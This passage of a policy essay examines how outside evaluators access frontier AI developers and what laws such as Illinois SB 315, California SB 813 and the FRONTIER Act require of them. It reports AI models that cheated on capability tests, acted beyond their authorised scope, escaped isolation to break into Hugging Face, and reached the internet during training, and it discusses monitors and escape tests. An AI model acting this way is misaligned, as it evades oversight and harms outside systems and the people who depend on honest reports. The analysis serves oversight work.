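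Apollo also cannot easily publish what employees tell it. Its terms, as thezvi quotes them, require either a formal attestation from OpenAI or evidence that Apollo can establish for itself. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI could decline, and Apollo could then publicly report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but an employee who wants to report something cannot count on Apollo to publish it.

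METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine saved versions of the model, training records and the output of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

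Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its six-week review, due to begin in early December, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use, and can run some of its own tests. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment but uses OpenAI's computing power and devices.

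Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. If it found that such a model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could not tell the public, even though many sections of recent incident reports concern models in internal use. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

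Goodfire will examine models' internal workings to help monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. This arrangement resembles specialist contract work more than independent oversight, but it could still reduce risk, perhaps more directly than a critical report would.

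The table sets these agreements beside Anthropic's with METR.

| Arrangement | Task | Time and staff | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Check four claims about subversion | Four months, six people | Agreed models and records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | First of two planned assessments | Saved versions and records from that run | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
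| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, staff approved by OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, safety documents | Its own report, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Models' internal workings | Findings as the work proceeds |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | Its own findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute |

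OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

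OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These terms are still much better than those ARC had with GPT-4. The early 2027 assessment will be a good test of whether OpenAI is working toward its promise or abandoning it. If Transluce still cannot speak freely to staff or report on internal models by then, the critics will have a stronger case.

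### Why developers limit access

Trade secrets are worth a lot in this industry. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An evaluator who took one company's latest methods to a rival eight months behind could therefore save the rival up to half the cost of matching that company. Evaluators could do this without taking any documents, because they may use what they remember at their next job.

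Security is another concern. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it outputs. Details of a safeguard could help criminals get around it, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes employees' time away from other safety work.

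Developers have less respectable reasons for secrecy too. Bucknall and colleagues mention hiding training data to avoid copyright claims, and switching versions so that evaluators test a safer model than customers get. In the earlier illustration, a developer with K above sH also saves money by weakening the test, and withholding records costs nothing, unlike training a model to fail. A developer trying to protect its launch might therefore ask for exactly the same limits as one trying to protect its secrets.

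Companies in other industries reduce the legitimate risks by giving outside inspectors temporary accounts, restricting them to the records they need, logging what they open, and keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably handle most of the problem in AI. However, employees may not speak openly in front of a minder. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

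People familiar with the talks between developers and evaluators told Reuters that one idea was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks between rivals less likely. It would also make a shared evaluator less useful, since part of its value comes from comparing what it learns at different companies, and it might require more researchers than the field has. A rule with fewer of these drawbacks might separate the staff who see training secrets from those who compare results across companies.

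### Hiding secrets from both sides

Evaluators also have information to protect, chiefly their test questions, which a developer could use for training. Bucknall and colleagues note that, for this reason, ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept another set fully hidden.

They describe the conflict using sets of information. A privacy problem exists if what the developer wants to keep private, P_D, overlaps with what the evaluator needs to know, R_E. If the evaluator's private information, P_E, also overlaps with what the developer needs to know, R_D, the two parties have a mutual privacy problem. For example, the evaluator may need a helpful-only model that the developer would rather not share, while the developer wants to check for misuse by reading prompts that the evaluator would rather hide.

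One technical solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Google's trial of a system that hides an evaluator's prompts has a similar aim. Another tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, for example that certain documents were not in the training set.

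These tools are not yet practical for most frontier evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the tools must become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once. An evaluator would also need to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. The tools help more with testing models than with examining a company, because an enclave can't replace a conversation with an engineer.

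### Stating what could not be checked

Apollo addresses the remaining limits with a right it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, including which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce has negotiated a similar right and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its findings.

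Such statements help readers decide how much to trust a clean result. In the earlier example, a clean result left about a 2% chance of danger after a thorough test and about 7% after a weak one. A reader who knows that the evaluator could not fine-tune the model or see its training records can tell that 7% is probably the better estimate.

The right could also make developers more open, because a refusal becomes public. Readers learn less from a refusal when developers with nothing to hide often refuse too. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and their developers refuse to share the relevant records 60% of the time. If developers of safe models refuse 20% of the time to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 25%. If developers of safe models also refuse 60% of the time, the chance stays at 10%.

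Better privacy tools would therefore make Apollo's remedy more effective. If they let developers of safe models share nearly everything, so that only 5% of those developers still refused, a refusal would raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to 57%. Until then, a developer can cite trade secrets for almost any gap, and readers will have trouble telling whether to believe it.

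## What developers have done with bad results

Even when an evaluator has good access and freedom to publish, the developer decides what to do about a bad result. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules for making these decisions. By late 2026, they had faced enough incidents and worrying test results for outsiders to compare those rules with what the companies did.

### The gate at OpenAI

A release gate is a rule that stops a company from releasing a model or using it internally until the company meets a stated condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets gates for three kinds of ability: hacking, speeding up AI research, and helping with biological or chemical weapons.

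Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For example, a model at the High level could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems from start to finish, while one at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

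OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not decided what safeguards would be enough for the Critical level, so it promised to halt further development at that level until it had.

OpenAI staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for further evaluation, which can include tests by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a separate report on the safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, can do so without the group, and appoints its members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

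OpenAI's commitment to use outside evaluators in this process applies only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. A group that advises the chief executive then considers their findings as evidence. NASA's safety officials were in a similar position in 2006, when Griffin overruled them and launched Discovery.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would still have to be more cautious than the rival.

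On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times had just reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). If the Financial Times report is right, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks weeks before it announced that a model had reached the Critical level.

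### The pause Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would have to pause.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The research organisation GovAI pointed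 out that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing safeguards (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

The timing is still uncomfortable, because two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Competition is enough to explain the change, so we can't infer that the approaching threshold caused it. But the change fits the earlier worry about promises that are easy to make while their conditions seem far from being met.

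Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, keeps a narrower duty to delay. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it must delay until its own are at least as good.

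A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, would trigger neither duty. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to such a model. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve.

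Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their comments may therefore come more than a month after the executives decide, although Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. The policy calls for reviewers to make recommendations but does not require Anthropic to follow them.

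The effect of outside criticism can be hard to trace, as it was after METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May 2026. When Anthropic revised its policy in July, it listed five main changes and linked none of them to METR, though it may have changed its practice elsewhere. In April, it had credited readers when it clarified two points in the policy, but said that neither clarification significantly changed the substance.

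*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word in February and would now do little that interfered with its business plans. Anthropic has since delayed the start of training on new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay counts against that prediction, but it is not evidence that an outside finding can make Anthropic stop.

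### GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after ARC Evals had found early versions ineffective at replicating on their own. The result was reassuring, though incomplete, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with a bad result.

Both companies later reduced the role of autonomous replication, the ability ARC had tested, in their policies. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating it as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because the company had concluded that its original threshold did not call for those safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI moved the ability from the list of dangers it tests for at every major release to a list of research subjects, because it thought the threat model was not mature enough. These judgements may have been reasonable, but they also show that a developer can change what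 counts as a bad result before it gets one.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were less comfortable for OpenAI, because the model's cheating made estimates of what it could do range from about 11 hours of a skilled person's work to more than 270. When a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework calls for better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate. If OpenAI treated cheating the same way, it would have to plan for a model that could do almost seven weeks of a skilled person's work.

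But METR also concluded that the model was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI defines that threshold as fully automated AI research, one sign of which would be several months of models improving five times as fast as in 2024. So although METR's findings were bad news about the test's reliability, they did not require OpenAI to stop anything.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal hacking test. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

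On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power required, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

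OpenAI announced the changes eight days before the report came out, so the published report cannot have caused them. The investigators could have passed on their findings privately, but in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the changes to the break-in itself and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

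A later change is closer to what METR found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, including by contacting agents they should be unable to reach. This test targets the behaviour METR had described. OpenAI may have added it because of METR's report, its own investigation or both, but it attributed the overhaul to the incident.

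The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured network setting, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a shutdown order.

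InfoCom reported that OpenAI later said the halt had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI had called the halt after its own model escaped, without waiting for an outside evaluator to recommend one.

### Astra and its successor

OpenAI's own tests of Astra also gave worrying results. On 7 August the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability, based on its latest internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold, making it the first that OpenAI had placed at that level.

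In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became this capable. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it already had worrying results for Astra. It later released the model with stronger safeguards, so the results did affect its decisions. But OpenAI appears to have settled on the standard for a Critical model while preparing to release one. A company in that position can easily choose a standard it expects to meet.

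Outsiders, including SecureBio, also tested Astra before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version without the filters OpenAI uses to prevent hacking. It reported on 28 September that the model attacked the software supply chain of targets outside the test's limits in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

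The institute had tested the earlier model, but the tests that reportedly led OpenAI to shelve the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, were OpenAI's own. Both reports describe models that went beyond their instructions, so the institute's findings may have made OpenAI look harder for the same fault in the successor. OpenAI could easily settle this by publishing when it received the findings and what it did next.

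GPT-6.1 Astra is still the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of a bad test result. It weakens the claim that developers never let safety tests interfere with a launch. But the decision came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI stood to lose far more than usual if it released a model despite a warning and the model then caused harm. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would do the same after a year without such an incident.

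### Who should have to prove what

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which argues that developers should have to prove their systems safe, also makes a broader case against outside evaluation. Its author knew of no outside evaluation that had led a company to block, postpone or restrict a model before release. Evaluators also depend on developers for access and present them as partners, which the author thinks makes the companies look more responsible than they are. The author also thinks evaluators draw money and attention away from campaigns for regulation. The author advises ControlAI, which runs such a campaign.

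The public record contains no clear example of an outside evaluator stopping a release. This is weaker evidence that developers ignore bad results than it may seem, because evaluators may have had none to report. Suppose that in each of METR's 12 evaluations in partnership with developers, there was a 10% chance that the model was too dangerous to release, and that METR would catch 80% of such models. There would then be a 37% chance that METR never had a bad result to report, in which case it would have stopped no releases even if developers were willing to act on every bad result.

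British and American government testers found problems before release that developers then fixed, and OpenAI changed its tests of gpt-oss after outside reviewers made recommendations. The claim that outside evaluation has never restricted a model therefore goes too far. But these documented effects are all repairs, which usually cost a developer much less than cancelling a launch, so developers may welcome this kind of advice and still resist a recommendation to stop.

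The charge that evaluators lend companies respectability is harder to test. ITPro reported that OpenAI announced its four agreements with outside evaluators in the week California sued it, and that the company pointed to its years of work with such groups. OpenAI also said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House accord. But the Hugging Face investigation revealed embarrassing facts about OpenAI, and METR has published a harsh review of Anthropic. Evaluators probably help a company's image most when they report narrow, reassuring results that the public mistakes for general approval.

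One reader who thought the essay overstated its case also objected that evaluators see themselves as neutral suppliers of facts, but a politician who hears from them that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may relax when governments should be preparing. This is a reason to publish forecasts alongside clean results rather than withhold accurate results, since people would stop believing evaluators who reported only the alarming ones.

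Developers have moved some way towards the essay's position on the burden of proof, at least in writing. In 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will develop into safety cases, the structured arguments that companies in aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough.

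Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If developers release every model unless a test shows danger, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous models without false alarms, they release 20 dangerous models and all 900 safe ones. Now suppose that developers must first show that a model is safe, and that half of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones meet this standard. They then release 5 dangerous models and 450 safe ones. If each dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm, as in the earlier illustration, the stricter rule is better for the public as long as holding back a safe model does less than about 33 units of harm.

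The result depends heavily on who judges the proof. If a lenient judge accepted the argument for 30% of the dangerous models, developers would release 30 of them, more than under the original rule. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive is normally the judge. Moving the burden of proof to developers therefore achieves little if they also decide whether they have met it.

OpenAI's latest proposal has the same weakness. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models exceed agreed capability limits. These limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because those scores come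 from the company's internal code. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

People who replied to the essay argued that future laws will need the evaluators' work, because legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. If competent evaluators already exist, a law can make their work compulsory and attach consequences to the results. One reader compared this with American drug regulation, where Congress first had decades of weaker rules and then, after a public outcry over a disaster, required drug makers in 1962 to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. Others pointed out that some laws on frontier AI already exist.

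The 2026 cases support part of this argument. METR and Redwood have now investigated a serious incident inside a developer, and the AI Security Institute has measured how often a frontier model goes beyond its instructions. A regulator could use both skills. But the cases also show that testers with such skills gain influence slowly, since OpenAI made its biggest sacrifices after its own tests and accidents.

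The essay also has not shown that evaluators crowd out regulation. Donors who gave METR $71 million might not have given it to a campaign for new laws, and some legislators may find a ban easier to support once a credible test exists for what it would cover. The essay's case would be stronger if developers used voluntary evaluations to persuade legislators to drop compulsory ones.

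## How law and liability change the incentive

Law can change what a developer gains by reducing risk in two ways. It can raise the cost of a bad test result (K in the earlier illustration), for example through a fine or a halt, or it can change how much the developer pays after an accident (sH). Most of the schemes that governments had adopted or proposed by December 2026 change K, though some of their supporters wanted to lower sH for developers that accepted a check.

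### Why liability and regulation work better together

Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when someone has been harmed. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed what the injurer owns, or when the injurer might never face a lawsuit. Frontier AI has features that favor each approach. A developer knows far more about its model than any official does, but it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, and investigators might never find out which model had helped the people who started it.

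In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. Liability lets each company adjust its care to its own risk, but the incentive to take care is too weak if some companies that cause harm escape a lawsuit or cannot pay.

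In a simple example, a developer that spends x on care has a 1/(1 + x) chance of an accident. An accident would cost 16 at one developer and 100 at another. The total of care spending and expected harm is lowest when the first spends 3 and the second spends 9. If victims win damages only half the time, liability alone leads the developers to spend about 1.8 and 6.1.

| Rule | Care at the safer developer | Care at the more dangerous one | Average total cost |
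|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3 | 9 | 13.0 |
| Best single standard, no liability | 6.6 | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| Liability alone | 1.8 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| Standard of 3 plus liability | 3 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard of 3, with a full shield for meeting it | 3 | 3 | 17.5 |

The best standard is much lower when liability exists, because the more dangerous developer already exceeds it. Shavell warned that if meeting the standard protected companies from liability, none of them would do more than it required. A government that offered this protection in full would have to raise the standard to 6.6, as the last row shows. That standard would waste money at the safer developer and still be too low for the more dangerous one.

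### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators, must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test prompts and results without permission.

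The developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could matter in a field with a few dozen organisations. The first is more worrying because the developer makes the comparison. If its own tests miss a new ability, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is safe enough to skip the outside test.

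The developer sends any outside reports to the EU's AI Office as part of a larger report on the model, and the public may see only a summary. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it, restrict the model or keep it off the market. But the developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, enough to make K substantial if the Commission is willing to impose it. Signing the code can count in a developer's favour when the Commission sets a fine, but it doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits over harm.

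### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the laws in California and New York have no comparable requirement.

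The developer hires an auditor to check whether it has complied with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The auditor reports on whether the developer complied and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The audit examines the company, so the auditor doesn't have to test a model. But according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a framework has to address third-party evaluations, and the law has rules for publishing audit results. An audit could therefore reveal that a developer promised an outside test for biological risks and then skipped it.

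Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The higher figure is 0.6% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the threshold and a negligible share for the largest. Under this law, most of K would have to come from customers, investors or courts that read an unfavourable audit.

Auditing a company against its own framework also gives it a reason to make vague promises. A developer that has promised to pause at a given threshold can fail the audit by not pausing, while one that has promised only to "consider" pausing probably can't. An auditor can recommend a stronger commitment, and publishing that recommendation would make a weak framework more embarrassing for the developer.

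### California's verifiers and the missing shield

California took a different route with SB 813. The state Senate accepted the Assembly's final amendments 37–0 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September, as the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same date and chapter number. Reports in August that the bill had failed were wrong.

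The law creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria. Developers do not have to use an IVO, but those that do can choose which one and pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the report does not have to include its findings on individual developers.

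A 2025 version of the bill would have helped certified developers defend themselves against claims for personal injury and property damage, but the final text does not include that protection. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A judge or jury can treat a careful audit as a sign that the developer took reasonable care and still find the developer liable. The audit could also hurt the developer if it contained warnings the developer ignored.

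This keeps most of the pressure that a shield would remove, but it leaves developers little reason to volunteer. One reason might be that the agency is supposed to let companies reuse audits done under similar rules. Designation could therefore help an IVO win the compulsory audit work in Illinois, which begins on the same day as California's deadline. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together the two laws may do more to create a supply of recognised auditors than to change how any developer behaves in the next year or two.

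Under SB 813's fee rule, developers can still drop a strict IVO, as Gujarat's plants could drop a strict auditor before the experiment. The agency can treat financial relationships as a conflict of interest when it writes its criteria, but the law does not require it to stop developers from switching IVOs.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American scheme is still a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require yearly audits of whether developers followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, if they had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework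 and safeguards were good enough.

The bill defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This standard is broader than checking whether a developer kept its promises, because a developer could keep every promise in its framework and still fail. The IVO also has to make a very hard judgement, since someone who expects large medical advances from AI could accept a risk that another assessor would find unacceptable.

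The developer would pick its IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a finding before an official saw it. The assessment would also cover models the developer uses internally. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad.

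After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it intended to do. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate, and its opinion would go to the government. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the corrections, though later regulations might. Its fines of up to $1 million a day apply to violations such as failing to retain an IVO, refusing access or misleading the government. A developer that responded on time but corrected nothing might therefore pay no fine unless the regulations closed this gap.

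If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison. No other scheme described here would let an outside evaluator's finding lead to a government halt within days.

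Although a pass would not protect the developer from lawsuits, the bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, perhaps nobody would agree to verify a frontier model for an ordinary fee. But the immunity would leave a careless IVO with only its licence and reputation to lose. Under the bill, it would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would therefore have good reason to put its warnings in writing.

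The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in this area. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those the bill was aimed at. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

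*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so her position improves from January, but a bill that has not passed by then has to start again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year, and a tech lobbyist questioned how comprehensive any new law would be.

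### A pilot and a promise

Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification. Broadband Breakfast reported that the governor signed the state's broad AI law, SB 5, even though CCIA, a tech trade group, had asked for a veto. A pilot will be most useful if someone also checks the verifiers, for example by having two of them examine the same system without seeing each other's report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five leading developers and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have some effect, because a company that announced an auditor and then quietly dropped it would look bad, and a court might one day treat the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. But a developer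 facing a costly delay could abandon the accord without breaking any law.

The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who must have an outside check | Who picks the checker | Who sees the result | What a failure triggers | What a pass protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | Developer | AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Mitigation, restriction or withdrawal; possible fines | Helps show compliance; no shield from lawsuits |
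| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500m revenue, from 2028 | Developer | Published under the law's rules | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m, for violations | The state's fines |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Developer, if it wants one | Developer; no duty to publish | Nothing automatic | Evidence in court, not a shield |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest developers | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Government and developer at once; redacted public copy | Correction plan; a possible government halt if the risk is imminent | No shield for the developer |
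| White House accord | Signatories, voluntarily | Company | No legal duty to tell anyone | No legal penalty | Nothing in law |

### Private verifiers and the most lenient one

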